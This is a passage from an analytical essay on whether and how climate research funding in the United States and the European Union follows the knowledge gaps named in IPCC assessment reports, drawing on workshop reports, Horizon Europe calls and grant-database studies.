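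Pielke also makes a more serious accusation, that the research took the place of action. In *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025), published in his newsletter The Honest Broker, he recalls why so many people supported the programme in 1990. Scientists expected more funding, and the White House budget office wanted control over growing budgets. Democrats hoped the research would lead to political action on climate, while Republicans saw it as a substitute for action.

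By 2002, Pielke thought that the scientists and the Republicans had got what they wanted. In *Wanted*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he and Daniel Sarewitz asked whether research aimed at "reducing uncertainty" had given decision-makers the information they needed, and whether it had impeded policy. They concluded that the research agenda was likely to reinforce inaction, and that scientists were among its main beneficiaries. Pielke recalls that people yelled at them when they presented this to a climate committee of the National Academies.

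The committee's plans give this some support. In 1989 it warned that responding to global change without a strong scientific basis "could be futile and costly". Since some uncertainty always remains, an official who wanted to put off a decision could quote that sentence for years. By fiscal 1993 the committee was more careful, writing that uncertainty was neither "an excuse for inaction" nor a justification for rash and expensive action.

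The best reply is that research and regulation can proceed together, as they did with the ozone layer. The same agencies studied ozone depletion under the same programme. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still working out what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and tightened it in 1990 as the results came in. The National Academies attribute the speed of that response to decades of earlier observation and research, but they also note that climate change is a far more complex problem.

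The Clinton administration is another difficulty for the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* says that the USGCRP continued to fund climate studies under Clinton, while the administration also proposed a package of tax credits and spending on renewable energy and more efficient technology. The same kind of research programme therefore existed under a president who, by Pielke's account, used it as a substitute for other policies and under one who proposed other policies alongside it.

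Congress did not pass a substantial bill to cut emissions until 2022, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics. But Pielke's evidence is mostly about motives. He was in a good position to know that some politicians supported research because they did not want to do anything else, but this does not show that they would have cut emissions without the programme. Opponents of regulation had plenty of other arguments, and they might have just spent less on science.

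The criticism about usable information is better supported. *USGCRP and Policy Relevance* (Pielke, 2004) describes the programme's administrators as avoiding policy questions at all costs because this was politically expedient. *Useable Information for Policy*, a later commentary, notes that the second Bush administration, the Clinton administration and much of the scientific community had all wanted to avoid discussing policy options. The administrators' caution is understandable, since their budgets depended on support from both parties. But a programme that will not discuss policy options has trouble finding out what policymakers need to know.

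### The reorganisation of 2001 to 2003

President George W. Bush declined to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, and turned to research instead. His administration started a climate research initiative, and in 2002 it placed both the initiative and the U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) under a new Climate Change Science Program. The USGCRP's *Program Structure* dates that name from 2002 to 2008. Critics such as Pielke and Sarewitz saw the turn to research as a repeat of what the government did in 1990.

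The administration did ask the National Academies to review both the draft strategy and the revised version, according to NOAA, and a committee led by Thomas Graedel of Yale University did so. The National Research Council's *Planning Climate and Global Change Research* (2003) noted that the previous decade's research had concentrated on understanding the Earth system. The committee called for the agencies to continue that research and add work that would explicitly support decisions, such as studies of likely impacts and of the choice between responses. It said scientists would have to set the agenda together with policymakers and other users.

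This was close to what Congress had required in 1990, and progress was slow. The 1990 Act also calls for a national assessment of climate change at least every four years. The Bush administration produced a series of separate reports instead of a single one. Pielke counts five full assessments in 35 years.

The National Academies' *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) concluded from the programme's history that it is effective only when it engages senior people in the White House budget and science offices. The IPCC's list could influence the 1992 budget because the committee that adopted it reported to those offices. This reporting line also left the programme dependent on whoever was in the White House.

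### Withdrawal

In April 2025 Politico reported that the Trump administration was cancelling the USGCRP's funding. Pielke corrected the report in The Honest Broker. The administration had cancelled a contract with the consultancy organising the next national assessment. The agencies still had billions of dollars for climate research, and the law still required an assessment. Later that month the administration also dismissed the assessment's almost 400 volunteer authors.

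Pielke thought that almost every administration had politicised the assessments, and he described the fifth, from 2023, as the work of climate advocates and companies with an interest in climate policy. But he wanted to repair the process. Among other changes, he proposed that authors first ask federal, state and local officials, businesses and civil society what information they needed. The IPCC has no such step for research funders, and one could have helped with the 1992 budget.

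The administration also sent no delegation to the IPCC's February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, China, where governments agreed on the outlines of the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. The United States had built a budget around the uncertainties in the first assessment, but it had no say in which questions the seventh would cover. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

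American scientists can still contribute through observer organisations, and in 2025 a group of US universities began nominating authors through the American Geophysical Union. Their findings will still reach the IPCC, but the United States no longer has an interagency committee with a reason to seek federal funding for research on the IPCC's open questions.

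## How do gaps in an IPCC report become a call for proposals?

The American committee turned the IPCC's list into a budget request within months because its members came from the agencies that would spend the money. Other funders have more to do, because someone first has to turn each gap into a study with a budget and a team.

Two organisations have left detailed records of how they followed up on gaps in IPCC reports. The WCRP, which has little money to give, brought IPCC authors together after AR4 and again after AR5, and compared the reports with its own plans. The European Commission, which does fund research, asked IPCC authors to write down the gaps and then wrote calls for proposals based partly on their answers.

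### Sydney, 2007

The WCRP held its first workshop of this kind in Sydney in October 2007, the year the IPCC published AR4. In its annual report, the WCRP gave the aim as beginning to resolve the "key uncertainties" that AR4 had left. Its partners were the IGBP and the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that plans the long-term measurements climate scientists need. According to GCOS, WCRP and IGBP's *Future Climate Change Research and Observations* (2008), the process had three steps:

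1. The organisers took the gaps from the Technical Summaries of Working Groups I and II and surveyed the lead authors of those volumes about them.
2. Some 66 IPCC authors and other experts met for three days to debate the gaps and the survey results.
3. The organisers sent a report to the steering committees of the three programmes, which would consider it when they next set priorities.

The survey's organisers went further than the IPCC's own lists by collecting views, for each shortcoming, on why AR4's authors had been unable to assess the subject, what harm this had done and what might solve the problem. The reason for a gap matters most to a funder, because it determines which research could close the gap.

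The participants singled out ice sheets and their effect on sea level, along with the water and carbon cycles. They also wanted predictions for the next 10 to 30 years, since most projections were for much further in the future, and a rolling review of research priorities based on society's needs. GCOS, WCRP and IGBP wrote that AR4 had greatly increased the demand for climate science, but investment in observations and analysis had not kept pace.

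But the process ended with committees of scientists, and none of its three steps required a funder to respond. Some funders must have known about the workshop, since NASA, NOAA and several Australian agencies sponsored it.

### Bern, 2014

The WCRP repeated the exercise for AR5 with a more elaborate design. From 8 to 10 September 2014, 79 people, about two-thirds of them AR5 authors, met at the International Space Science Institute in Bern. Guy Brasseur of the WCRP and Thomas Stocker, a co-chair of Working Group I, co-led the steering committee. The Swiss environment agency paid much of the cost.

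The committee began with Working Group I's list of key uncertainties. In the workshop report, *IPCC AR5* (Sommeria, 2015), David Carlson, then the WCRP's director, credits calibrated language with making those uncertainties easy to extract. The organisers surveyed around 500 IPCC authors and WCRP scientists about the list and received 46 replies, mostly from people who were already coming to Bern. *Lessons learnt from IPCC AR5 for climate change research and WCRP* (Bony, Brasseur and colleagues, 2014) reports that about three-quarters of the respondents were IPCC authors. Most respondents were from Europe or the United States. With so few replies, the results are at best a rough guide to what climate scientists thought.

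The results are still interesting because the respondents had to rank the gaps, which AR5 had not done. Asked to pick three of the twelve uncertainties about observations, they most often put rain and snow over land first. However, three of the twelve entries were about ocean temperature, each at a different depth. When the organisers counted these as one, ocean heat content moved into first place, with ten votes out of 38. Such a ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the IPCC has divided its list, which a funder who counts votes could easily miss.

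Tropical cyclones and semi-empirical models of sea level ranked lowest among the entries on future climate. AR5 had reported low confidence on both. The respondents evidently did not treat low confidence as a reason to give a subject priority.

In Bern the participants split into eight break-out groups. Six corresponded to the WCRP's Grand Challenges, the research priorities it had already chosen:

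- clouds, atmospheric circulation and climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given increase in greenhouse gases)
- climate extremes
- regional sea-level rise
- the cryosphere, meaning the Earth's snow and ice
- regional climate information
- water availability

The WCRP's criteria for a Grand Challenge include some of what the IPCC's lists lack. A challenge must identify a specific barrier to progress and be tractable, meaning that researchers are likely to make significant progress on it within five to ten years. The criteria also require measurable results and a subject that can capture the public's imagination.

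The coordinators of the Grand Challenges led these six groups, usually with one AR5 author from outside the challenge. AR5 authors led the other two, on subjects that no Grand Challenge covered. One dealt with atmospheric chemistry, aerosols and the carbon and other chemical cycles, and the other with changes over a decade or so. Every group had to identify the major gaps AR5 revealed, propose a strategy for the next five to eight years, and list the observations and models it would need.

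AR5 reported that sea ice around Antarctica was growing while models simulated a decline, but the literature was not sufficient to explain why. By 2014 researchers had proposed several mechanisms. The cryosphere group concluded that these now needed systematic testing, and suggested a workshop to plan a common set of model experiments. It made a similar point about glaciers. When AR5 closed, no published work had addressed how much of the world's glacier loss humans had caused, although observations and models both existed. The field lacked a coordinated attempt to combine them, which is far cheaper than a new satellite.

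The group on decadal change did the same for the lack of measurements in the deep ocean. It proposed extending Argo, a worldwide network of drifting floats that measure the ocean, to depths below 2,000 metres. The group did not estimate what this would cost, but the proposal was specific enough for a funder to do so.

### What the workshop found

Carlson writes that when the organisers asked about research gaps in AR5, by which he means omissions, participants answered "almost none". He doesn't find this surprising, given how thoroughly the IPCC consults and reviews. Another possible explanation is that most of the people in the room had written the report. Survey respondents did name many subjects they thought AR5's lists had missed, including permafrost, soil moisture, monsoons and El Niño. But in one part of the survey, Bony and colleagues found "no agreement at all" about which missing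 subjects mattered.

The second finding was that the Grand Challenges matched AR5's uncertainties well, "perhaps not surprisingly but certainly not inevitably", as Carlson puts it. But the workshop was a weak test of this, because the organisers had arranged most of the discussion by Grand Challenge and put the coordinators in charge, so the participants were bound to find a good deal of overlap. The challenges are also broad, and it would be hard to list climate uncertainties that had nothing to do with clouds, ice, water, sea level or extremes.

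The four areas where participants did not find a match are therefore more informative:

- heat in the ocean, especially the deep ocean, and ocean circulation
- natural variability and human-caused change over years and decades
- the regional and near-term effects of aerosols and other short-lived pollutants
- the carbon cycle on land and in the sea, which climate models needed to include

Even here the organisers had anticipated most of the answer. The last three areas were the subjects of the two extra break-out groups, so the steering committee must have known beforehand that the Grand Challenges did not cover them. The exception is the ocean. Carlson admits that it seemed underrepresented in the meeting's agenda, and survey respondents had put it first once the organisers combined the entries. This is the best evidence that the WCRP learned something new by comparing AR5 with the plans.

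The Bern workshop reaffirmed all six of the WCRP's Grand Challenges in light of AR5 and suggested a possible seventh on decadal prediction. The WCRP later added challenges on near-term prediction and carbon feedbacks.

In his summary of the survey, Sommeria concludes that many of the suggestions were "not necessarily innovative". He writes that working through the IPCC's gaps could highlight specific issues and "may provide additional support to some already agreed upon research" plans. He adds that the IPCC could probably help scientists who were requesting better observations, data and infrastructure. The US committee used the IPCC's list in much the same way in 1991, when it matched the list to satellites NASA already wanted. The WCRP is in a weaker position than that committee, because it can only give its members an argument to take to their own funders.

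One respondent wrote that large, long-term investment in three major climate centres might bring real progress but was unlikely to happen, and that agencies would go on paying for parts of the problem "on a short term basis".

### The Commission's list

The European Commission has used IPCC reports in its planning since at least the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4). The IPCC released AR4's Synthesis Report on 17 November 2007, and two days later the Commission opened a symposium in Brussels on the report and the Commission's own climate research. The Commission's staff paper *Integrated climate change research following the release of the 4th Assessment Report* lists the priorities and gaps that emerged at the symposium.

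To see how such a list becomes money, it helps to know that an EU call consists of topics. A topic is a text that describes the research the Commission wants, what it should achieve and roughly how much a project may cost. Universities and institutes form consortia and apply for it. One topic under Horizon 2020 had the IPCC in its title. In CORDIS's *Addressing knowledge gaps in climate science, in support of IPCC reports*, from the EU's database of research, applicants could choose one of three subjects:

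| Subject | What the Commission wanted | EU contribution per project |
|---|---|---|
| Climate processes | Less uncertainty in projections, through work on clouds, aerosols, oceans, ice and other processes | €6–8 million |
| Tipping points | Better understanding of abrupt changes, their impacts and their early warning signs | €6–8 million |
| Antarctic ice core | Help in drilling ice 1.5 million years old | About €10 million |

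The topic presents the IPCC as a user of the results and, despite its title, does not refer to any list of gaps in an IPCC report. Its three subjects correspond to uncertainties identified in AR5, above all clouds and aerosols, but Commission officials chose them and the text does not explain why. Applicants for the ice core subject had to build on Beyond EPICA, an earlier EU project on the same core, so a group of researchers already had a plan for this gap.

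The Commission was more open about its sources for Horizon Europe. Its research department assembled a group of leading European scientists who had worked on AR6 and asked them to identify the most pressing research themes, to inform future calls. *The Next Frontier for Climate Change Science* (Bednar-Friedl, Berndes and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, has 27 authors, including Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I for AR6, and Jim Skea, who became the IPCC's chair in 2023. Two other authors, Jochem Marotzke and Sonia Seneviratne, had each chaired a break-out group in Bern. All 27 wrote as individuals, so the IPCC's ban on recommendations did not apply to them.

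The 52 gaps are grouped into 11 clusters, and each gap has its own page. The page covers what is unknown, why it matters for policy, and which of the three Working Groups' fields it concerns. Flags mark gaps that relate to aims in Horizon Europe's legal basis, such as international cooperation, artificial intelligence and gender. The subjects range from the exchange of heat and moisture near the Earth's surface to the politics of phasing out fossil fuel infrastructure. The last cluster has only one gap, on reflecting sunlight back into space.

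The Commission said that it wanted to fund "the most critical areas", but Bednar-Friedl and colleagues listed the gaps in random order, with no priorities between clusters or within them. The Commission planned to invest over €1 billion in climate science under Horizon Europe, which was not enough to fund every gap for long at the scale of these projects. Commission officials therefore still had to make the hardest choice, between one worthwhile gap and another. The lack of a ranking may have been deliberate, because the researchers would have found it awkward to rank one another's fields, and officials keep more freedom without one.

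The Commission also had sources other than the IPCC authors. Future Earth, an international network for sustainability research, used *Help Fill Knowledge Gaps In Climate And Biodiversity Science* (2023) to invite outside submissions for another report, also meant to inform Horizon Europe from 2025 onwards.

### From the list to the topics

In the introduction to its 2025 climate science topics, the Commission recommended *The Next Frontier* and the European Climate Risk Assessment, the EU's own study of the dangers it faces, as evidence on gaps. The German advisory firm Steinbeis Europa reproduces that text in *Climate sciences and responses for the transformation towards climate neutrality*. The main 2025 call offered €83.5 million for six topics, according to *Horizon Europe* (2025) by CINEA, the EU agency that runs such calls.

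The topics themselves are less explicit. For example, CORDIS's *Advancing Earth System Models to increase understanding of Earth system change* lets applicants choose from eight kinds of process, including aerosols' effect on clouds and the interaction of ocean and ice, but cites no list of gaps. Often only the titles can be compared. Some are very close to one of the 52 gaps, and others have no counterpart.

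| Horizon Europe topic | Budget | Closest title among the 52 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and limits of adaptation (2025) | €18 million | Adaptation effectiveness and limits at different degrees of warming |
| Disinformation and communication on climate change (2026) | €15 million | Communicating climate science to policymakers and the public |
| Performance of climate policy instruments (2027) | €9 million | Assessing the performance of climate policy instruments |
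| New scenarios for climate and sustainability (2027) | €24 million | Mitigation and adaptation in integrated scenarios |
| Climate and weather models for Africa (2026) | €21 million | None |
| Economics of climate change and the cost of inaction (2026) | €16 million | None |

The first budget comes from CINEA (2025) and the others from the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme for 2026–2027. A similar title does not prove that officials took the topic from the list, since some resemblance is likely with 52 gaps across all of climate science. The topics without a counterpart on the list are easier to interpret. The Commission connected the African topic to its partnership with the African Union, and it wants the projects to lead to more African scientists taking part in the IPCC. So it also funds topics that serve its own policies, even when they are not on the AR6 list.

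### The applicant names the gap

The Commission took a different approach to one topic in the 2026 calls, "Closing knowledge gaps on Earth system science", which did not specify a subject beyond the physical science that Working Group I covers. The topic had a budget of €45 million, about a third of the money for climate science topics that year, and the Commission expected to fund about seven projects of €5–9 million each.

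The topic text explains what counts as a gap. Evidence may be insufficient or divergent, a finding may have low confidence, or uncertainty may be high. CORDIS's *Closing knowledge gaps on Earth system science* names AR6 and *The Next Frontier* among the places to look, and adds that science has moved on since AR6's authors stopped collecting evidence. Applicants then had to do four things:

1. Identify the gap or gaps they wanted to work on.
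2. Show why recent and current research is unlikely to deal with the issue sufficiently.
3. Explain how their project would advance the science.
4. Show why the research matters for policy.

The second requirement covers what other teams are about to find, which an IPCC report cannot show because its authors assess published work. By 2026, another funder's grants may already be closing a gap identified in 2021. If so, a new grant would add little, however important the question is.

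The Commission's conditions rule out many proposals in practice. Suppose a team wanted to study the long-term trend in the number of tropical cyclones by looking for sand that past storms left on coasts. The gap would be easy to identify, because AR6 reports low confidence in that trend. But the Commission also asked for proposals that its other topics did not prominently address, and it had planned topics on extreme events and past climates for 2027, worth €32 million between them. Reviewers might well conclude that the team should wait for those.

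The requirement has drawbacks too. It is hard to prove that nobody else will solve a problem, and applicants have an incentive to play down their competitors' work. Well-connected teams also know more about unpublished projects than newcomers do, although the Commission said it wanted newcomers. To help them, it had the first stage judged blind, so applicants could not name their institutions or staff.

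The Commission let applicants choose the gap, so it also gave up control over which gaps it would fund. In its 2026 topic on climate monitoring, it reserved at least one grant for the best proposal in each of three areas, if that proposal was good enough. The €45 million topic has no such rule. If the seven best proposals are all about clouds, the Commission will fund all seven.

### Who chose what

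It took more than four years to get from AR6's volume on physical science to this topic, even with an expert list to work from. In February 2025 the European Commission circulated its *Draft orientations towards the work programme 2026-2027* (2025), warning that it might drop or add elements later. That October it sent the full draft, *Horizon Europe* (2025), to member states for discussion.

| When | Who | What they chose |
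|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Authors of AR6's physical science volume | Which findings had low confidence |
| By early 2024 | Commission's research department | Which scientists to ask about gaps |
| February 2024 | The 27 scientists | The 52 gaps, unranked |
| February to October 2025 | Commission officials, who then consulted member states | The topics, their budgets and conditions |
| December 2025 | The Commission | The final programme |
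| April 2026 | Applicants to the €45 million topic | Which gap to propose |
| After each deadline | Reviewers | Which proposals were good enough |

IPCC authors gave their input at the beginning, and officials, governments and competing researchers made the decisions after that. Only officials, in consultation with member states, chose how much funding climate science should receive and how to divide it between subjects. None of the published documents explain how they divided it.

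### Judges of their own work

One objection to both routes is that the scientists who name the gaps may later apply for the money to fill them. At Bern, the coordinators of the Grand Challenges led the discussion of whether their own challenges were the right ones. *The Next Frontier* has 27 authors, all active researchers, and the special conditions of the €45 million topic do not exclude them. The Commission is stricter with its own scientists. In a 2027 topic on extreme events, its Joint Research Centre may join a winning consortium, but may not help prepare the proposal and will receive no money.

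The conflict of interest looks manageable for individual authors. No author gains much from placing one page among 52 unranked ones, and all the names are public. Other people review the proposals, and in the €45 million topic they do the first review without knowing who wrote them, though in a small field they can often guess the team from the method. Still, the alternative would be to ask people who know less about the science to identify the gaps, or to let researchers lobby officials in private.

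A bias towards whole fields is harder to prevent. If a funder asks climate scientists what is missing, they will mostly name things that climate scientists can study, even if they answer honestly. In the survey before Bern, respondents wanted better observations and data above almost everything else, and neither the survey nor the panel of 27 was set up to consider competing uses of the money. But scientists don't always argue for more of their own kind of work. Some respondents thought that modellers had not yet made full use of the simulations they had run for AR5, and one asked for "Less model runs but more thought and coordination".

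The people who use climate research had little part in either route, and Pielke made the same complaint about the American programme. In a talk in Bern on what these users need, Krishna Kumar Kanikicharla and Bruce Hewitson pointed out that most decision-makers care about a particular place, and about things like the length of dry spells or the start of the rainy season, so the large-scale averages scientists use to judge their models are of limited value to them. A farmer or a water manager could have made the same point, but the organisers had sent the survey to IPCC authors and WCRP scientists. The organisers regretted that very few replies came from developing countries, where these examples matter most.

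The Commission brings users in after officials have chosen the subject. Applicants to its 2026 topic on the cost of inaction, for example, have to design their projects together with governments, companies or other stakeholders.

### Evidence ahead of the report

The final deadline for the €45 million topic was 8 October 2026. The projects are unlikely to begin before 2027, about six years after AR6's volume on physical science, and will need several more years to publish. Much of their work may come too late for AR7. A funder who wants to influence the next assessment therefore has to fund research before the previous one has gone through all these steps.

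The IPCC has joined in such planning before. It held a workshop with the WCRP and the IGBP on new science for AR5 four years before the first volume of that report appeared (IPCC, 2009). Scientists met in London in 2025 to discuss research for AR7 in the same way. The Special Report on 1.5 °C shows why early planning is attractive, since its authors had to appeal for studies after governments had already set the question.

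The Commission has put money behind the same idea. One of its 2025 topics, which CORDIS lists as "Climate simulations data and knowledge for optimal support of IPCC Assessments and International Policy", is meant to supply AR7 and later reports. Much of this work depends on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that IPCC authors can compare the results. The centres have to agree on those experiments years ahead, which is why the cryosphere group in Bern wanted its sea-ice experiments in the next round of CMIP. Tying research to the IPCC's timetable also has drawbacks. Some respondents to the Bern survey worried about the growing burden that assessments put on scientists, and about having enough time to make sense of one set of simulations before starting on the next.

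The evidence for AR7 also depends on continued measurements. In its 2026 topic on climate monitoring, the European Commission told applicants to set aside resources to assess and reduce the damage from the United States' "divestment" from monitoring networks. The IPCC had not listed this gap, so officials had to add it themselves.

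## Does climate research money follow the gaps the IPCC names?

In the American budget for 1992 and the Commission's calls, the funders openly said they had used the IPCC. A funder who ignored the Panel would have had no reason to say so, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. Researchers have tried to get a wider view by counting publications that cite IPCC reports and searching databases of millions of grants. Their counts show a good deal about where climate research money goes, but much less about why.

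### What would count as influence

Suppose the IPCC names a gap, and five years later funders are spending heavily on it. They may have read the report, or they may have been going to spend the money anyway. Four kinds of evidence would help to tell the difference:

- **Timing:** spending on the subject rises after the report that names it, and not before.
- **Wording:** calls for proposals or grant applications refer to the gap. This is easy to check but weak, because an official can add a reference to the IPCC to a call that is already written.
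- **Budget shift:** the subject takes a larger share of the money. Its total alone says little, since almost every subject gains when climate research as a whole is growing.
- **Comparison:** subjects the IPCC named gain more than similar subjects it left out. This is the hardest evidence to collect and the most useful, because a new report is never the only thing that changes in a given year.

The US research plan for 1992 used the IPCC's wording, but this is weak evidence that the plan followed the IPCC, because the agencies had included the same uncertainties in their plan a year earlier.

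### Citations to the reports

Vasileiadou, Heimeriks and Petersen (2011), in *Exploring the impact of the IPCC Assessment Reports on science*, counted the scientific publications that cited any of the first four IPCC assessments and identified their disciplines and countries. Each assessment had more impact than the one before, even after they adjusted for the growth of climate research. Most of the citations came from the geophysical sciences and from rich Western countries, though both biases weakened over time.

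The IPCC's reports reached more and more researchers outside climate science, but this does not show that the reports changed where research funding went. A citation appears after someone has already paid for the work, and it doesn't show which part of a report the researcher used. Vasileiadou and her co-authors thought the pattern suggested that the references were "quite generic". A biologist who studies beetles might cite the IPCC to establish that the climate is warming, without having looked at any of the knowledge gaps it names.

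The European Commission's *Informing global climate action* (2022), a factsheet on EU research funding, nevertheless cites this study to support its claim that IPCC reports "directly influence" the climate research agenda. The claim may be true, but counting citations can't establish it.

Better support comes from studies of particular fields, which Petersen, who co-wrote the citation study, reviewed in a book chapter, *Disciplines* (2022). He concludes that the IPCC has "an active presence in determining what research gets funded". One of his examples is palaeoclimatology, the study of past climates. Its researchers have justified their funding partly by saying they could help test the climate models that the IPCC relies on, and their opportunities increased as the IPCC gave reconstructions of past climates more weight. This is evidence of both wording and timing, but for only one field,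 and Petersen does not compare it with fields that the IPCC neglected.

### Counting grants

Grant databases give more direct evidence because they record money. The one most researchers have used is Dimensions, a commercial collection of grant records from funders around the world. In *The Landscape of Climate Research Funding*, Hook, Adams and Szomszor (2017) searched it for grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title, keywords or abstract. Hook ran Digital Science, which has a stake in the firm behind the database. They found more than 27,000 projects starting from 2003 to 2016, worth $14.6 billion.

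Climate projects made up 0.6% of all projects in the database that started in 2003 and 1.2% of those that started in 2006. The share reached about 1.75% in 2009 and stayed there until 2016. The study measured shares because the database covers some years better than others.

The timing is weak evidence that the IPCC caused the rise. The share had already doubled before AR4 came out in 2007. It kept rising for two more years, but AR5, published in 2013 and 2014, had no visible effect. A change of vocabulary can't explain much of the rise either, since grants that mentioned "global warming" were always a small fraction of the total. Still, a steady total could hide large shifts between subjects, and the data end only two or three years after AR5.

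Adaptation doubled its share of climate projects over a decade, to about 15%, and mitigation's share also grew. The shares of atmospheric science, oceanography and geology fell. A funder following Working Group I's lists of gaps, which are full of oceans, clouds and ice, would have shifted toward those fields instead. A funder following Working Group II might have favored adaptation and mitigation, but so might one who had never read an IPCC report and thought the basic science was settled. Hook and colleagues interpret the shift roughly as funders moving on from describing the problem to responding to it.

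The database also leaves out a large part of the money, because it covers only competitive grants, not the block funding that governments give to institutes and agencies. Germany and France pay for much of their research through institutes, so their funding looks far smaller than it is. The missing agency budgets matter even more for the IPCC's gaps, because they pay for most of the satellites, ships and floats. NASA alone accounted for 68% of what Congress gave the American programme in 1992. A search of competitive grants would have missed most of the satellite money that the IPCC's list helped to justify.

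### The social sciences

The best-known study of climate grants, Overland and Sovacool's *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), is about social science research on climate change, which funders may have neglected. It used data from the Dimensions database on 4.3 million awards, worth $1.3 trillion, from 333 funders in 37 countries. Overland and Sovacool analysed 1990 to 2018 because they found hardly any social science research on climate change before 1990.

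The study used two searches of titles and abstracts to find climate grants, which gave a lower and an upper estimate. The narrower search used 9 terms that clearly concern climate change, such as "greenhouse gas". The broader one used 89, including "heat pump" and "electric vehicle". The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of 1,500 social science grants from the narrower search to see which were about mitigation. People often quote the resulting percentages without saying what they are percentages of.

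| Figure | What it measures | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.38% to 4.59% | All climate research | All research money in the database, 1990–2018 |
| About 10% ($4.6 billion) | Climate research in the social sciences and humanities | All climate research money ($44.6 billion, midway between the two searches) |
| 5.21% | Social science research on mitigation | All climate research money |
| 0.12% | Social science research on mitigation | All research money in the database |

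The last two figures do not match Overland and Sovacool's dollar estimate for the social science of mitigation, $393 million. That is less than 1% of their $44.6 billion for climate research, compared with 5.21%, and about 0.03% of the $1.3 trillion, compared with 0.12%. The 0.12% appears to be 5.21% of their lower estimate for climate research, 2.38%. The $393 million may cover only the 1,500 grants in the sample, but they do not say so. The amount is tiny whichever figure is right, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

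The categories are also debatable. Dimensions uses machine learning to assign each grant to a field, and Overland and Sovacool then divided the fields into two groups. They put public health, urban planning and farm management with the natural and technical sciences, although researchers in all three often study how people behave. They put archaeology and literary studies in the other group. The broad search also picked up engineering work on biofuels and solar panels, so their main finding, that the natural and technical sciences received 770% more, does not compare climate physics with social science. On mitigation, though, they deliberately counted in a way that worked against their own argument, by including doubtful cases and projects on the consequences of climate policy.

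Sovacool himself later wrote, with Daniels and AbdulRafiu in *Science for whom?* (2022), that findings like those of 2020 "do not stand unchallenged". They cite an analysis by Callaghan and colleagues of more than 400,000 publications on climate change, which found the social sciences over-represented in IPCC reports and agriculture and engineering under-represented. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because IPCC authors can cite a small literature heavily, and how often they cite it doesn't show how much funding it received.

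Sovacool and his colleagues also built their own dataset from the records of 154 research councils in 17 countries and the European Commission. They began with 114,201 possible projects, removed duplicates and incomplete records, and wrote to the researchers behind 45,200 of them. Almost half of the researchers' addresses no longer worked. They then picked 1,500 projects at random for a questionnaire, and 1,000 ended up in the sample. One researcher replied, "I do not recall this project," and another had led a project "only in name".

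In this sample, 27% of the projects involved the social sciences or economics, whereas the earlier study found that these fields received about 10% of the money. But Sovacool and his colleagues searched for work on adaptation, energy, transport, industry and climate engineering, which leaves out most of the physics of the climate. British and EU funders also supplied more than three-quarters of the money in the sample. The social sciences evidently have a larger role in research on responses to climate change than in climate research as a whole.

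Some funders defended themselves when the 2020 study appeared. The European Research Council, which funds researchers' own ideas, pointed out that 23% of its annual budget went to the social sciences, though that is a share of all its research, not of its climate research, according to Times Higher Education's *Social sciences miss out on climate change research funding*. The German Research Foundation (DFG) said it awarded grants based on the excellence of proposals and had no special initiative for social science on mitigation, as Eco-Business' *This surprising fact about research funding could explain why it’s so hard* reported.

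The DFG's answer suggests that the IPCC has limited influence on funders who pick the best proposals on any subject. These funders have no list of priorities for an IPCC report to change, so a report can affect what they fund only through the researchers who apply.

Overland and Sovacool show that the social science of mitigation received little funding. They argue that it deserved more because societies already know how to cut emissions and mostly fail to do it, though they acknowledge an interest as social scientists. They did not check what the IPCC had named as a gap, or when, so their findings don't settle whether the money followed the IPCC. Petersen's chapter provides some of that history. In the 1990s, IPCC-influenced money went to reducing uncertainties in the physical science, and much less of it went to the human side of climate change. This suggests that funders did follow the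 IPCC, and that the IPCC directed them mainly toward physics.

### Research on Africa

Africa is a better test because the records let us compare one region with the rest of the world. Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues (2021), in *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa*, searched a later version of Dimensions that held $1.51 trillion in grants from 1990 to 2020. At most 3.8% of the world's climate research money went to African topics, though Africa has almost a fifth of the world's population. When they read the grants one by one instead of using keywords, their estimate of the total for Africa fell from $1.26 billion to $620 million.

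Institutions in western Europe and the United States received 78% of that money, and African institutions 14.5%. Publications follow a similar pattern. According to Research Professional News' *Less than half of research papers had African authors*, a South African team found that only 42% of papers on climate change in Africa involved a researcher from an African institution.

Up to 2010, climate research received about the same share of research funding for Africa as worldwide. After that, its share was higher for Africa, reaching 10% in some years, while the worldwide share never passed 4%. Overland and colleagues suggest that this could be a response to the risks the IPCC described in AR4 in 2007.

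This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing influence, since it combines timing, a budget shift and a comparison. But at almost the same time, in the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, rich countries promised new climate finance to poorer ones, with Africa among the priorities. Some research funders draw on aid budgets, so the increase could have come from the Accord, from AR4, or from both. Funders do not seem to have targeted the most vulnerable countries, since Overland and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.09) between spending on research about a country and its vulnerability to climate change.

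They also sorted the grants by the seven areas of risk that AR5 had identified for Africa. Food, ecosystems and fresh water received the most, while health, cities, poverty and conflict received far less. This comparison can't show whether being on the IPCC's list brought an area more funding, because all seven areas were on it and most of the grants predate it.

The IPCC then reported the funding gap itself. A figure in AR6's Africa chapter shows that research on Africa received around 4% of climate research funding. The IPCC cites Overland and colleagues for this number, and one of them, Nicholas Simpson, was a lead author of the chapter. The IPCC rarely states a gap so directly in terms of money, and this one is recent enough for someone to measure what funders do next.

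### Why unfunded subjects may never appear as gaps

Every study of whether funding follows the gaps the IPCC names has a problem, because past funding affects which gaps the IPCC can identify. IPCC authors assess published work, and researchers mostly publish what somebody has paid for. When a subject is well funded, researchers write many papers about it, and IPCC authors can compare the results, notice disagreements, and record an uncertainty. If nobody has funded a subject, there may be no papers to compare and no disagreements to notice.

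Research funding could match the gaps the IPCC names because funding a subject can lead the IPCC to list it. The effect of aerosols on clouds appears among the IPCC's uncertainties partly because funders have supported work on it for decades. Without data on spending from before the report, a match between well-funded subjects and those the IPCC lists would show very little about whether the IPCC influenced funding.

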